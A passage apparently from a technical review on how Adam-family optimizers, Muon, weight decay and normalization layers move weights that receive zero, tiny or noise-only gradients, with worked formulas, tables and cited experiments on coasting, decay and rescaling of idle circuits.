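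If the new gradient is about as large as the old ones were, the part of v left over from the old gradients becomes smaller than the part added by the new one after 58 idle steps at β2 = 0.95, or 6,900 at β2 = 0.999.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, the paper that introduced the optimizer, give 3.2η as the limit on a single step at the 0.999 setting, reached only when every earlier gradient was zero. A short burst of gradients can exceed it. Ten equal gradients after a long idle spell bring m/√v to 6.5, because m builds up over ten steps while v has hardly begun to. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) proves a looser limit of 10η per step, which does hold. The exact maximum follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

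largest possible m/√v = (1 − β1)/√((1 − β2)(1 − r²))

This maximum is 1.2 for β2 = 0.95 and 7.3 for β2 = 0.999. A gradient reaches it by growing steadily until it stops, by 6% per step in the first case and 11% in the second.

| | β = (0.9, 0.95) | β = (0.9, 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Coasting if m/√v = 1 when the gradient stops | 12η | 9η |
| Total travel from one gradient after a long idle spell | 5.8η | 32η |
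| Most coasting possible after any history of gradients | 14η | 66η |
| The same, as a share of a weight of 0.02 at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 21% | 99% |
| Steps until 99% of the coasting is over | 58 | 44 |

The slower second moment makes coasting slightly shorter for a regularly used weight, but far longer for one that has just come back into use. *Adafactor* (2018) reports a related problem in translation models. With β2 = 0.999 and no learning-rate warmup, updates were larger than intended and training was unstable. The paper cautions that the instability might have caused the large updates rather than the reverse.

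### Stale momentum in sparse networks

Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, observed both effects and called them "stale momentum". They trained small image classifiers in which only the most strongly activated neurons respond to each image, so the others get no gradient. When a neuron was inactive for a whole batch, Adam still changed its weights a tenth to a fifth as much as those of active neurons. SGD with momentum changed them less. Plain SGD and RMSProp, which is roughly Adam without the first moment, didn't change them at all.

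Under Adam and RMSProp, many neurons gradually died, meaning they no longer responded to any image. None died under SGD with momentum on the same images. RMSProp doesn't keep moving a weight after its gradient stops, so this coasting can't be the main cause. Bricken and colleagues attribute the deaths to the very large updates they recorded when a neuron became active again after a period of inactivity. These updates were largest under RMSProp, followed by Adam.

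The isolated-gradient calculation explains this order. With a second-moment decay of 0.99, RMSProp moves a weight by 10η in a single step. Adam with β2 = 0.99 moves it by only η on the first step, but by 10.5η in total. The two optimizers carry the weight almost equally far, and momentum mainly spreads the journey over several dozen steps. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, found something consistent with this when simulating the output score of a rare token at the same settings. Adding momentum to RMSProp changed the logarithm of the token's long-run probability by at most 0.06. (Such a token also gets a tiny gradient on every other step, which has effects of its own.)

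Momentum shrinks at every step while the gradient is zero, which also casts doubt on a common explanation of stale momentum. Sparse autoencoders are trained to split a language model's internal activity into interpretable features, and some of these features die during training. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) attributes this partly to momentum that "continues to accumulate" while a feature is inactive. The paper's remedy, SparseAdam, preserves the old momentum instead of removing it, so any benefit more likely comes from preserving v, which keeps the next update from being too large.

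### An accidental test on 3.6 billion weights

The overflow bug described earlier, which erased every gradient on some steps of training Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, shows how far weights coast in a language model. Liu and colleagues analyzed 300 steps of one such run, with β = (0.9, 0.95), λ = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. On the 48 steps with zeroed gradients, the 3.56 billion weights outside the input embedding still moved by a median norm of 0.245, compared with 0.263 on the 247 clean steps.

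The coasting formula predicts the first figure from the second. The first step without a gradient should be r = 0.923 times as long as the step before it, and 0.923 × 0.263 is 0.243. The agreement is a little lucky, since these are medians over steps with different learning rates, and some zeroed steps came right after other zeroed steps. It is still a good check of the formula's first step, but it doesn't test later steps because the gradients soon returned.

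The movement of 0.245 includes both momentum and weight decay, which Liu and colleagues don't separate. A rough estimate suggests that nearly all of it is momentum. At this learning rate, decay removes at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ of each weight per step. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the 3.56 billion weights have a combined norm of about 1,200, so decay contributes about 0.002, or 1% of the movement. A typical weight moved by about a fifth of the peak learning rate, which suggests that m/√v was typically about 0.2 in this run.

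Weights without momentum shrank as expected. When a batch contained a token whose input row had decayed to almost zero, the bug erased the gradient that would have made the row grow again. The row had no stored momentum, so it shrank by about two parts in a million, which matches ηλ.

Even on clean steps, most of the movement came from earlier batches. Liu and colleagues calculated that momentum and decay alone would have moved the weights by 0.240, while the new batch contributed 0.114. The two parts were nearly perpendicular, so their norms don't add. Momentum kept the weights moving through a zeroed step, but this did not make up for the lost batch. With a fix that prevented the overflow, the model predicted Telugu text as well after 800 steps as the faulty run did after 1,000.

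### Optimizers whose coasting doesn't fade

Under Adam, a weight soon stops moving once its gradient stops, because its steps shrink along with m/√v. Some newer optimizers use only the direction of the momentum, not its size. Lion, for example, moves each weight by η times the sign of a mixture of momentum and gradient. When the gradient is zero, the sign stays the same as the momentum shrinks, so the weight keeps moving by the full η per step until the momentum is too small for the computer to represent. This takes thousands of steps at Lion's usual settings.

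Muon should behave similarly when an entire matrix receives no gradient, as when a mixture-of-experts router sends no tokens to an expert. Muon normalizes the momentum matrix before each step, so shrinking the whole matrix by a common factor doesn't change the step. The expert would therefore keep taking full-sized steps until its momentum was about as small as the constant that prevents division by zero in the normalization. At the usual momentum setting of 0.95, each tenfold drop takes 45 steps, so this could last a few hundred steps. This estimate is deduced from the update rule rather than measured, and it assumes that the training framework records the missing gradient as zeros. If the gradient is None instead, no optimizer keeps moving the tensor.

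### Why decay outlasts coasting

Under AdamW, a weight that stops receiving gradients keeps moving on the momentum left from earlier ones. At β = (0.9, 0.95), each step without a gradient covers about 8% of the distance that momentum can still carry the weight, and only another gradient can add more momentum. Weight decay doesn't depend on momentum, so it continues to shrink the weight as long as the learning rate is above zero.

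With m/√v = 0.2, as in the Nemotron run, and η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, momentum moves a weight of 0.02 by about 4% after its gradient stops. Most of that movement happens in the first 30 steps, whereas weight decay takes about 1,200 steps to move the weight as far.

Coasting on momentum can enlarge or shrink a weight, because it continues whatever change the last gradients were making, whereas weight decay always pulls the weights it applies to toward zero. If training was still strengthening a circuit when its gradients stopped, coasting briefly strengthens it further. Over a long idle period under AdamW, decay has the larger effect, and coasting can matter again only if new gradients keep restarting it.

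## What does Adam do when the gradient is tiny but not zero?

The coasting figures assume that the gradient stays at exactly zero, which is rare inside a transformer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* counted zero gradients while training five language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, to solve math problems by reinforcement learning (the model writes answers and a program scores them). About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, for every model and learning rate tested. Many of these gradients may be tiny, since the count includes any nonzero value, even 10⁻¹², but Adam can move a weight about as fast on a tiny gradient as on a large one.

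### How Adam cancels the size of the gradient

Suppose a weight gets the same gradient g at every step. Its first moment m settles at g, and √v settles at |g|. Each step then has the size

η × |g|/(|g| + ε)

When |g| is much larger than ε, the fraction is close to 1 and the weight moves by about η. The table uses the common default ε = 10⁻⁸ and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Steady gradient | Size of Adam's step | Steps to move 0.02 with Adam | Steps with plain gradient descent at the same η |
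|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.00η | 67 | 6,700 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.99η | 67 | 67 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.50η | 133 | 6.7 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0099η | 6,700 | 670 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0001η | 670,000 | 67 trillion |

Adam moves a weight as fast with a gradient of 10⁻⁶ as with one of 10⁻², to within 1%. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ can therefore change a weight by its own magnitude in 67 steps, whereas weight decay takes 23,100 steps to halve a weight that gets no gradient. The output rows of absent tokens may get such small, steady gradients. When the gradient is below ε, the step shrinks in proportion to it, and a gradient of exactly zero produces no step.

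How much ε slows a nearly idle weight depends on the size of its gradients. Training code usually averages the gradient over the batch, so if a weight matters for only one token in four million, a gradient of 0.01 on that token becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is below ε. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that averaged gradients were often so small that Adam's steps began to depend on the scale of the loss. Lowering ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ fixed this, and some of the largest runs used an even lower value.

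*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) points out that gradients also shrink as models get wider, so any fixed ε eventually becomes too large. It cites an experiment in which lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a model with 4.6 billion parameters, which suggests that the larger ε had been suppressing useful updates. The paper also proposes Adam-atan2, which replaces the division with an arctangent function and has no ε, so even a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ produces a full-sized step. When developers lower or remove ε, weights with tiny gradients lose whatever protection it gave them.

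The table also assumes that the gradient stays the same however far the weight has moved. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different $\varepsilon$* (Kyo, 2026) tested a similar assumption on the output row of one rare token. While a model trained, Kyo calculated how far the row would have moved if it had received the same gradients under a different ε. When ε rose by a factor of 10,000, the row kept 8.9 to 11.4 times more of its movement than this calculation predicted. For a factor of 1,000, the prediction narrowly passed the test. This is probably because a row slowed by ε stays further from where the loss is pushing it, so its gradients stay larger for longer. Kyo limits the claim to one row, one model family and one corpus, but the result suggests that ε slows some weights much less than the simple arithmetic implies.

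### When the gradient is only noise

If a circuit isn't needed for the current data, the gradients on its weights may have no consistent direction. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) works out what AdamW does when gradients are pure noise, meaning they average zero and are independent between batches.

Counting the later steps on which momentum still carries it, a gradient g moves the weight by about η × g/√v in total. For pure noise, g²/v averages about 1, so each gradient eventually moves the weight by about η, up or down at random. Independent random moves add up through their squares. After T steps the average squared distance is η²T, so without decay the weight has typically wandered

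η√T

Individual steps are smaller than the learning rate η. Kosson and colleagues' formula gives a step size of η√((1 − β1)/(1 + β1)), or 0.23η at β1 = 0.9, which is close to the typical step in the faulty Nemotron run. Over many steps, a weight moves farther than it would if steps of that size were independent, because successive steps share most of their momentum and tend to go in the same direction.

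With weight decay, the average squared weight changes at each step as follows:

average of θ² ← (1 − ηλ)² × (average of θ²) + η²

Decay removes about 2ηλθ² and noise adds η². The two balance when θ² = η/(2λ), so the weight settles at a typical size of

√(η/(2λ))

At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, this is 0.039. Without decay, noise would reach 0.02 after (0.02/0.0003)² ≈ 4,400 steps, about a fifth of a decay half-life. The next table shows how a weight of 0.02 changes at a constant learning rate after its useful gradient has stopped and only noise remains. The last column measures how closely a long row of such weights still points in its original direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

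| Steps of pure noise | Left of the original 0.02 | Typical size of the added noise | Similarity to the original row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 4,400 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.68 |
| 23,100 (one half-life) | 0.010 | 0.034 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.03 |

Noise overwrites the weight's original value. Decay shrinks that value at the same rate as in an idle weight, but random movement adds more than decay removes, so the weight ends up larger than it began. An idle row shrinks but keeps its direction, so scaling it back up would restore it. Rescaling would not restore a nearly idle row, because noise can replace its original values while its length stays the same. The norms that revealed the untrained tokens in OLMoE would therefore miss this kind of loss.

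The learning rate affects wandering more strongly than it affects decay. At a tenth of the rate, 3 × 10⁻⁵, the half-life is ten times as long, but without decay, noise would need a hundred times as many steps to move a weight the same distance. With decay, the wandering levels off near 0.012, so it typically never reaches 0.02. Most of the wandering therefore happens while the learning rate is high. Larger batches reduce the noise in each gradient, but they don't make each step smaller, because dividing by √v cancels that reduction too.

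### How noisy are real gradients?

In *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether gradients are mostly noise. They set β1 = β2 and measured how much each weight's recent gradients varied compared with their running average. They rescaled this ratio so that it should follow the distribution of 2/Z², where Z is a standard normal random number, if the gradients are pure Gaussian noise. They measured it in pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, on models with 160 million to about 1 billion parameters. The measurements stayed close to this distribution over a broad range and changed little between early and late training.

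This fit covers only the 10 to 20 steps included in the running averages, so it can't rule out a weak but steady push. Suppose the average gradient is 1% as large as the noise. It moves the weight by about 0.01η per step, or 0.01ηT over T steps, compared with η√T for the noise. The push overtakes the noise after 10,000 steps. Over a long run, a weight can therefore move mostly in one direction even if its gradient looks like noise in every short window.

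Kosson and colleagues tested whether the gradients are independent. In two filters of a normalized image classifier, each new gradient was nearly perpendicular to the momentum, as independence implies. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, there were small but consistent deviations. New gradients tended to point against the momentum, so they partly reversed recent movement. They also tended to point against the weights, so the updates pushed the weights outward and weakened the effect of decay. The predicted weight norms and turning speeds were still reasonable.

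*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* provides a rough check on the predicted size of 0.039. It reports a median weight magnitude between 0.010 and 0.018 in five released models, while pure noise that settles at the predicted size would have a median magnitude of about 0.026. The match is only approximate, but these models had different training settings, and their learning rates had probably fallen by the end of training.

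These measurements all cover ordinary weights, not circuits known to be out of use. If a wandering weight harms predictions on the current data, later gradients will push it back, and GPT-2's reversing gradients are consistent with that. A weight can wander freely only along directions that don't affect the current loss. So 4,400 steps is probably a low estimate for a weight driven by noise alone.

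### Why shrinking gradients gives little protection

Continual learning means training a model on a series of tasks without losing the earlier ones. Some methods try to do this by shrinking the gradient in directions that mattered for earlier tasks. Halving the gradient halves the movement under plain gradient descent, but under Adam it halves both m and √v, so the two reductions cancel.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, studied how much protection this removes. If a method multiplies the gradient by 1 − α, √v shrinks by the same factor, so the effective learning rate in the protected direction is 1/(1 − α) times what it would be if v tracked the unmodified gradient. They measured this ratio in a 256-million-parameter model at eight values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 and found it within 8% of the prediction. At α =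 0.5, for example, the predicted ratio is 2 and they measured 2.14.

They then trained the model on eight kinds of text in turn. They chose a hard case, in which the gradient directions for successive kinds overlapped strongly and the protection had a fixed strength. Their forgetting score, which measures how far the results on earlier text fall from their best, was 13.2 with no protection and 12.5 and 12.8 with two standard protection methods, so these methods barely reduced forgetting.

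An easier version of the benchmark gave more direct evidence about the cause. Forgetting was 12.6 without protection and 11.0 when both of Adam's averages, m and v, used the shrunken gradient. It fell to 9.1 when m still used the shrunken gradient but v used the unmodified one. Shrinking that v to a quarter, the factor the formula gives for α = 0.5, raised forgetting back to 10.8.

The cancellation is only partial, though, because shrinking the gradient did help in the easier version. Adam rescales each weight separately, while a protected direction usually mixes many weights, so Hu and colleagues' formula is exact only when the direction coincides with a single weight. They call the formula a diagnostic, not a theorem about Adam, and regard the shrinking of v as one contributing mechanism. In the hard case, computing v from the unmodified gradient raised forgetting to 14.1. Forgetting fell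 to 9.4 only when they also adjusted the strength of protection to the overlap. Their corresponding change also reduced forgetting by 0.9 under SGD with momentum, which has no v, compared with 1.8 under AdamW. So v probably explains only part of the failure.

### Movement outside the span of the data

Adam can also change how a layer responds to inputs unlike anything in the training data. In a linear layer, the gradient on one neuron's weights is a sum of input vectors, each multiplied by an error. Plain SGD therefore moves the weights only within the span of the training inputs, the set of vectors that can be built by scaling and adding them. If a trigger input is perpendicular to every training input, SGD doesn't change the neuron's response to it. Neither does SGD with momentum, because momentum is a sum of past gradients.

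Adam divides each coordinate of the update by its own √v, which can turn the update out of the span of the training inputs. Suppose every training input is a multiple of (1, 0.01). Every gradient is then also a multiple of (1, 0.01), so SGD moves the weights only along that line. If the gradients keep the same sign, Adam enlarges the second coordinate a hundredfold relative to the first and takes steps of η × (1, 1). Each step then changes the neuron's response to the input (−0.01, 1) by 0.99η, even though that input is perpendicular to all the training data.

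Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved an extreme version for least-squares classification. Let X be the matrix of training inputs and y the list of labels, and suppose the weights start at zero. SGD converges to the smallest-norm weights that fit the data, which lie within the span of the training inputs. If some multiple of sign(Xᵀy) also fits the data, Adam, RMSProp and AdaGrad all converge to that instead. This solution gives weights of equal size to all features correlated with the labels, however weakly.

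Wilson and colleagues used this to construct a dataset in which one feature always equals the label and the rest are useless, with many appearing in only one training example. SGD classified new examples correctly as long as the training classes were not too unbalanced, while the adaptive methods labeled every new example positive. They deliberately chose an extreme example, so it shows that the effect can be severe but doesn't show how large it usually is.

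In a transformer, a layer might have several thousand input coordinates and see millions of tokens per batch, so the inputs probably have at least a small component in nearly every direction, leaving few directions with no gradient at all. SGD moves weights very little along directions where that component is tiny, but Adam can move them much further. Training with Adam is therefore more likely to change the model's response to a trigger that barely overlaps with the training data, even without weight decay.

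### GatedAdamW and Muon

Two newer optimizers treat weak gradients differently. GatedAdamW, which Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, introduced, can hold back weights whose second moments are small. In ordinary AdamW, ε in effect multiplies each normalized step by √v/(√v + ε). GatedAdamW turns this factor into a separate gate with an adjustable sharpness a:

gate = d^a/(d^a + ε_gate^a)

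Here d is √v plus a tiny constant for numerical safety, and ε_gate is the threshold at which the gate is half open. With a = 1 and no safety constant, this is exactly AdamW. For a weight whose √v is a tenth of the threshold, the gate is 0.09 at a = 1, 0.01 at a = 2 and 0.24 at a = 0.5. So when a is below 1, GatedAdamW moves such weights more than AdamW does.

A high threshold and a sharp gate would keep nearly idle weights from responding much to tiny gradients. The gate doesn't apply to weight decay, so weights subject to decay would still shrink, much as idle ones do. Loshchilov and Ginsburg combined GatedAdamW with several other changes, including fixing the lengths of weight vectors instead of decaying them. Their 30-billion-parameter model needed about half as many tokens as an unnormalized AdamW model to reach the same loss, but they did not test each component separately, so the gate's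 contribution is unknown.

Muon, by contrast, enlarges weak updates by evening out the strength of the momentum across a whole matrix. A momentum matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, a sum of simple patterns whose strengths (singular values) are the diagonal entries of Σ. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, which sets every nonzero strength to 1, so a pattern that was a hundred times weaker than another has equal influence on the update.

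This can help a model learn rare things. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) reviews evidence that Muon learns rare classes in unbalanced data better than Adam does and common classes equally well, which is also the main claim of *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025). But Muon enlarges weak noise just as it enlarges a weak signal. *Adam Improves Muon* (2026) proposes explicitly adjusting for gradient noise.

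Muon treats a row with zero momentum very differently from a row with almost none. If M is square and has no zero singular values, every row of UVᵀ has a length of exactly 1, so a row with very little momentum moves as far as a row with a lot. A row with exactly zero momentum only decays, because UVᵀ equals M multiplied on the right by another matrix, which leaves a zero row at zero.

In practice, Muon only approximates UVᵀ, using a few rounds of matrix multiplication. The usual five rounds can enlarge a weak pattern, relative to the overall size of M, by a factor of at most about 480, so patterns far weaker than 1/480 of that size still get reduced updates. This gives the weakest rows some protection, as ε does in Adam. But that protection depends on how strong a row's momentum is relative to the rest of its matrix, so shrinking all the gradients together doesn't protect more rows.

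## What do normalization layers add?

Unlike optimizers, which change weights, normalization layers rescale the activations those weights produce, so the next layer always receives a vector of standard size. This can cancel some of the shrinkage that weight decay causes. It can also strengthen or weaken a circuit whose weights haven't changed.

BatchNorm works on one unit of a layer at a time. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the unit's value x over all the examples in the batch, and outputs

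γ × (x − μ)/σ + b

where the gain γ and the bias b are learned. LayerNorm uses the same formula but takes μ and σ over all the units of the layer for a single token, so the other examples in the batch don't matter. RMSNorm, the usual choice in recent language models, skips the mean and divides the token's vector h by its root mean square:

RMSNorm(h) = γ × h/√(mean of h² + ε)

This ε is separate from Adam's. It is usually 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, and it puts a floor under the denominator.

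### Weights whose size cancels out

Suppose a normalization layer directly follows a group of weights w. Doubling all of them doubles x, μ and σ together, so the output stays the same (ignoring ε). Weights like this are scale-invariant: only their direction affects the output. For any positive number c, the loss L satisfies

L(cw) = L(w)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives

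w · ∇L(w) = 0

so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. Differentiating with respect to w instead gives

∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

so halving the weights doubles the gradient. The reason is geometric. The loss depends only on the direction of w, and at half the distance from the origin, the same change of direction takes half as much movement.

The type of normalization determines whether it cancels the effect of shrinking a single neuron's weights. Kosson and colleagues note that BatchNorm makes each neuron's weights scale-invariant separately, while LayerNorm makes a layer's weights scale-invariant only as a whole. If decay shrinks one idle neuron's weights in a layer with LayerNorm and the other neurons' weights keep their size, LayerNorm doesn't cancel the shrinkage.

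van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, drew a surprising conclusion from this cancellation. People used weight decay to keep networks simple, but shrinking scale-invariant weights leaves the network's function exactly as it was. What changes is how fast the weights learn.

Few weights in a transformer are exactly scale-invariant. Query and key weights come close in models with QK-Norm, which normalizes the queries and keys that determine which earlier tokens an attention head attends to. If decay halves all the query weights of an idle head, the head still attends to the same tokens. But QK-Norm doesn't normalize the values or the head's output, so decay of the value and output weights still shrinks what the head adds to the network's computation.

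### Smaller weights are easier to overwrite

The effect of a step on scale-invariant weights depends on the step's size relative to the size of the weights. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so an SGD step also doubles and the relative change quadruples. Adam normalizes by the size of the gradient, so its step stays about the same and the relative change only doubles. In van Laarhoven's terms, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖² under SGD and η/‖w‖ under Adam, where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights.

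Weights in use have something to offset decay. Because their gradient is perpendicular to them, every SGD step makes them slightly longer, by Pythagoras' theorem. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, writes the combined effect with decay as

new ‖w‖² = (1 − ηλ)² × ‖w‖² + η² × ‖g‖²

The two terms balance when ‖g‖/‖w‖ = √(2λ/η). An idle group has no gradient term, so it shrinks below the size at which groups that still receive gradient settle. When data that uses the idle group returns, its weights turn faster than theirs. Kosson and colleagues measure this turning as the angle between a neuron's weights before and after a step. Their formula for AdamW gives about 0.1 degrees per step for a neuron in balance at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, λ = 0.1 and β1 = 0.9. A neuron that has decayed to half its balanced size turns about 0.2 degrees for a step of the same length.

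The next table applies this to the weight of 0.02 from earlier examples, at the same learning rate. The third column uses the 5.8η that a weight moves in total after a single gradient following a long idle spell. The last column uses the distance η√T that gradient noise randomly moves it in T steps, ignoring further decay.

| Size left after decay | Weight | Movement from one new gradient, relative to the weight | Steps of noise until the wandering equals the weight |
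|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.02 | 9% | 4,400 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 17% | 1,100 |
| 25% | 0.005 | 35% | 280 |
| 10% | 0.002 | 87% | 44 |

A scale-invariant circuit can decay to a tenth of its size without changing what it computes, but a few dozen noisy steps could then destroy it. A test of the circuit's behavior before those steps would show no loss.

There is good evidence that learning speed depends on this ratio. In van Laarhoven's experiments on a small image classifier with BatchNorm, test error was roughly constant across settings with the same predicted effective learning rate. Resetting the weights to length 1 after each step almost eliminated the influence of λ, except when λ was very large.

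Language models follow the same rule more closely than the theory can explain. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. They varied the learning rate and the weight norms, but kept the ratio between them on the same schedule in the runs they compared. Across 26 comparisons, the median difference between loss curves was 0.0025, whereas changing only the random seed shifted the loss by more than 0.01. The cause of this close match is still unknown. It can't be exact scale invariance, because transformers don't have it, and freezing the gains of the RMSNorm layers made the match several times worse although it brought the model closer to scale invariance.

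Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a model with λ = 0.1, then trained it again without weight decay, adjusting the learning rate to keep the ratio the same. The two loss curves differed by only 0.005 on average. An idle weight would shrink in the first run but keep its size in the second, so a loss curve gives almost no information about whether idle weights have decayed. The researchers limit their claim to the loss, and caution that runs with matching losses can still differ in their parameters and representations.

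### When shrinking weights destabilize training

Decay can also shrink scale-invariant weights so far that training becomes unstable. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derive the size at which this happens from the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. This curvature scales as 1/‖w‖². Halving the weights, for example, doubles their gradient and halves the distance over which it changes, so the curvature grows fourfold.

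Near a minimum with curvature H, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηH. If ηH exceeds 2, each step overshoots to a point further away than where it began. Let ρ be the curvature times ‖w‖², which stays the same as the weights shrink. The critical norm is then

√(ηρ/2)

Suppose a layer has a norm of 10 and a curvature of 10, and η is 0.03. Then ηH is 0.3, which is safe. But ρ is 1,000, so the critical norm is about 3.9, and steps start to overshoot once decay shrinks the norm to 39% of its starting value.

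Li and colleagues first tested this in small networks that classify handwritten digits. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.03, loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) became increasingly pronounced in networks with BatchNorm or LayerNorm, but not in networks without normalization. They then ran 100 random seeds for each setting and found that a layer's norm had crossed its predicted threshold before 606 of 615 instabilities. They found no sustained crossing without an instability, though this may be partly because their filter discarded brief crossings.

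Li and colleagues also trained a transformer with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens at λ = 0, 0.5 and 1. Loss spikes became more frequent as λ rose. Exempting the feed-forward (MLP) weights from decay made spikes rarer and lowered the loss. The nonzero values of λ are 5 and 10 times the usual 0.1. At the peak learning rate of 10⁻³ and λ = 0.5, a weight that receives no gradient would halve in about 1,400 steps. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often this problem occurs with ordinary training settings. They also state that their threshold doesn't strictly apply to transformers, whose residual connections break scale invariance.

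An idle circuit doesn't cause such spikes, because the loss on the current data doesn't depend on the circuit's weights and so has no curvature along them. The circuit can shrink below its critical norm without any sign of trouble, and spikes become a risk only when the relevant data returns.

What happens then depends on the optimizer. If scale-invariant weights have a gradient norm of 1 when their own norm is 1, and decay shrinks them to a norm of 0.01, their gradient norm grows to 100. With η = 0.01, a single SGD step then has length 1, which restores the weights' original size but turns them by more than 89 degrees. The larger norm makes the next steps small, which stabilizes training. Adam's steps don't grow with the gradient, so the weights take longer to recover their size. Amin (2026) argues on similar grounds in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* that adaptive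 optimizers stabilize themselves more weakly under normalization.

### An idle circuit's share of the residual stream

Most normalization in a transformer acts on the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer normalizes the sum before reading it, so the effect of a circuit's output depends on how large that output is relative to the rest of the sum.

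Suppose that, when its trigger appears, an idle circuit adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10, and that the two are perpendicular. Their sum has length √101. The next table gives the circuit's part of the sum after scaling the total to length 1. (RMSNorm scales it to √d for a vector of d entries, which leaves the proportions the same.)

| What happens | Rest of the stream | Idle circuit | Circuit's part after normalization |
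|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| Everything halves | 5 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Only the idle circuit halves | 10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Only the idle circuit shrinks, to 17% | 10 | 0.17 | 0.017 |

Normalization cancels a shrinkage that affects the whole stream. If only the idle circuit shrinks, its contribution to the normalized stream falls almost in proportion, unless the circuit dominates the stream when it fires. For example, if the circuit adds a vector of length 10 to a perpendicular stream vector of length 1, and the sum is normalized to length 1, the circuit's contribution has length 0.995. Halving the circuit's output lowers this only to 0.981.

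Real training falls between these cases, since the weights in use often shrink too. When Defazio trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens with AdamW, the weight norms fell rapidly as the learning rate dropped. Apte reports that the average norm in a 932-million-parameter model peaked early and then fell steadily.

The noise equilibrium from the previous section gives a rough limit on how much this helps an idle circuit. At equilibrium, a weight's typical size is proportional to √η. In the last quarter of OLMoE's cosine schedule, η falls from 23% to 10% of its peak, so weights in use should keep at least about 66% of their size. Idle weights shrink to 17% over the same period, so their size relative to the weights in use falls to at most about 26% of what it was. The gap widens over longer idle periods, because idle weights shrink exponentially while weights in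 use shrink only in proportion to √η.

### Rescaling without a gradient

BatchNorm can change how a network responds to a trigger even when every weight stays fixed. During training it normalizes with the current batch's mean and standard deviation, but at test time it uses fixed values, normally running averages from training. By default in PyTorch, each batch moves the running averages a tenth of the way toward its own statistics.

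A unit might respond strongly to a trigger and weakly to everything else, so that its values have a standard deviation of 1 while the trigger is in the data and 0.2 after it disappears. BatchNorm's running estimate of the standard deviation falls to about 0.21 within 50 batches of the trigger disappearing, so if the trigger comes back at test time, the normalized response is nearly five times as large as before. This adjustment doesn't depend on the learning rate and takes dozens of steps, whereas weight decay takes thousands. However, BatchNorm is found mainly in image networks and rarely in language models.

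LayerNorm and RMSNorm keep no running averages, but active tasks train their gains, and every circuit that reads a normalized vector shares those gains. If training on the current data lowers one channel's gain from 1 to 0.8, an idle circuit that reads this channel receives 20% less from it, although the circuit's own weights are unchanged. Unlike weight decay, gain changes can also strengthen the circuit's input. The size of the effect depends on how much the active tasks still change the gains.

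Some newer methods normalize the weights themselves. Loshchilov and Ginsburg's transformer, nGPT, rescales each weight vector to length 1 after every update instead of using weight decay. A weight that receives no gradient can still shrink if it shares a vector with weights that do. Suppose a row starts as (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and an update changes only the second entry, to 0.9. The length is now √(0.36 + 0.81) = 1.082, and dividing by it gives (0.555, 0.832). The first entry has shrunk by 7.5% even though it received no gradient. If no entry in a row changes, its length stays 1 and rescaling has no effect.

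Real steps are much smaller. If an update is perpendicular to the row and its length is a fraction δ of the row's, the reset multiplies every entry the update left unchanged by 1/√(1 + δ²), or about 1 − δ²/2. At δ = 0.0077 this removes 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the entry, the same fraction as weight decay removes at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1. The two match because a step of that length also balances such decay in ordinary training. Replacing decay with unit-length rows therefore protects rows that receive no updates at all, such as the input embeddings of unused tokens, but gives little protection to entries that receive no updates in rows where other entries do.

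Hyperball, an optimizer method from *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), fixes the norm of a whole matrix instead of the norm of each row. The update rule in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) multiplies every entry of the matrix by the same factor after each step, so even a completely idle row shrinks if other rows in its matrix are learning. If each step is 1% of the matrix norm and perpendicular to the existing weights, an idle row's norm would halve in about 14,000 steps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* mentions row-by-row constraints as a possible alternative, which would remove this effect.

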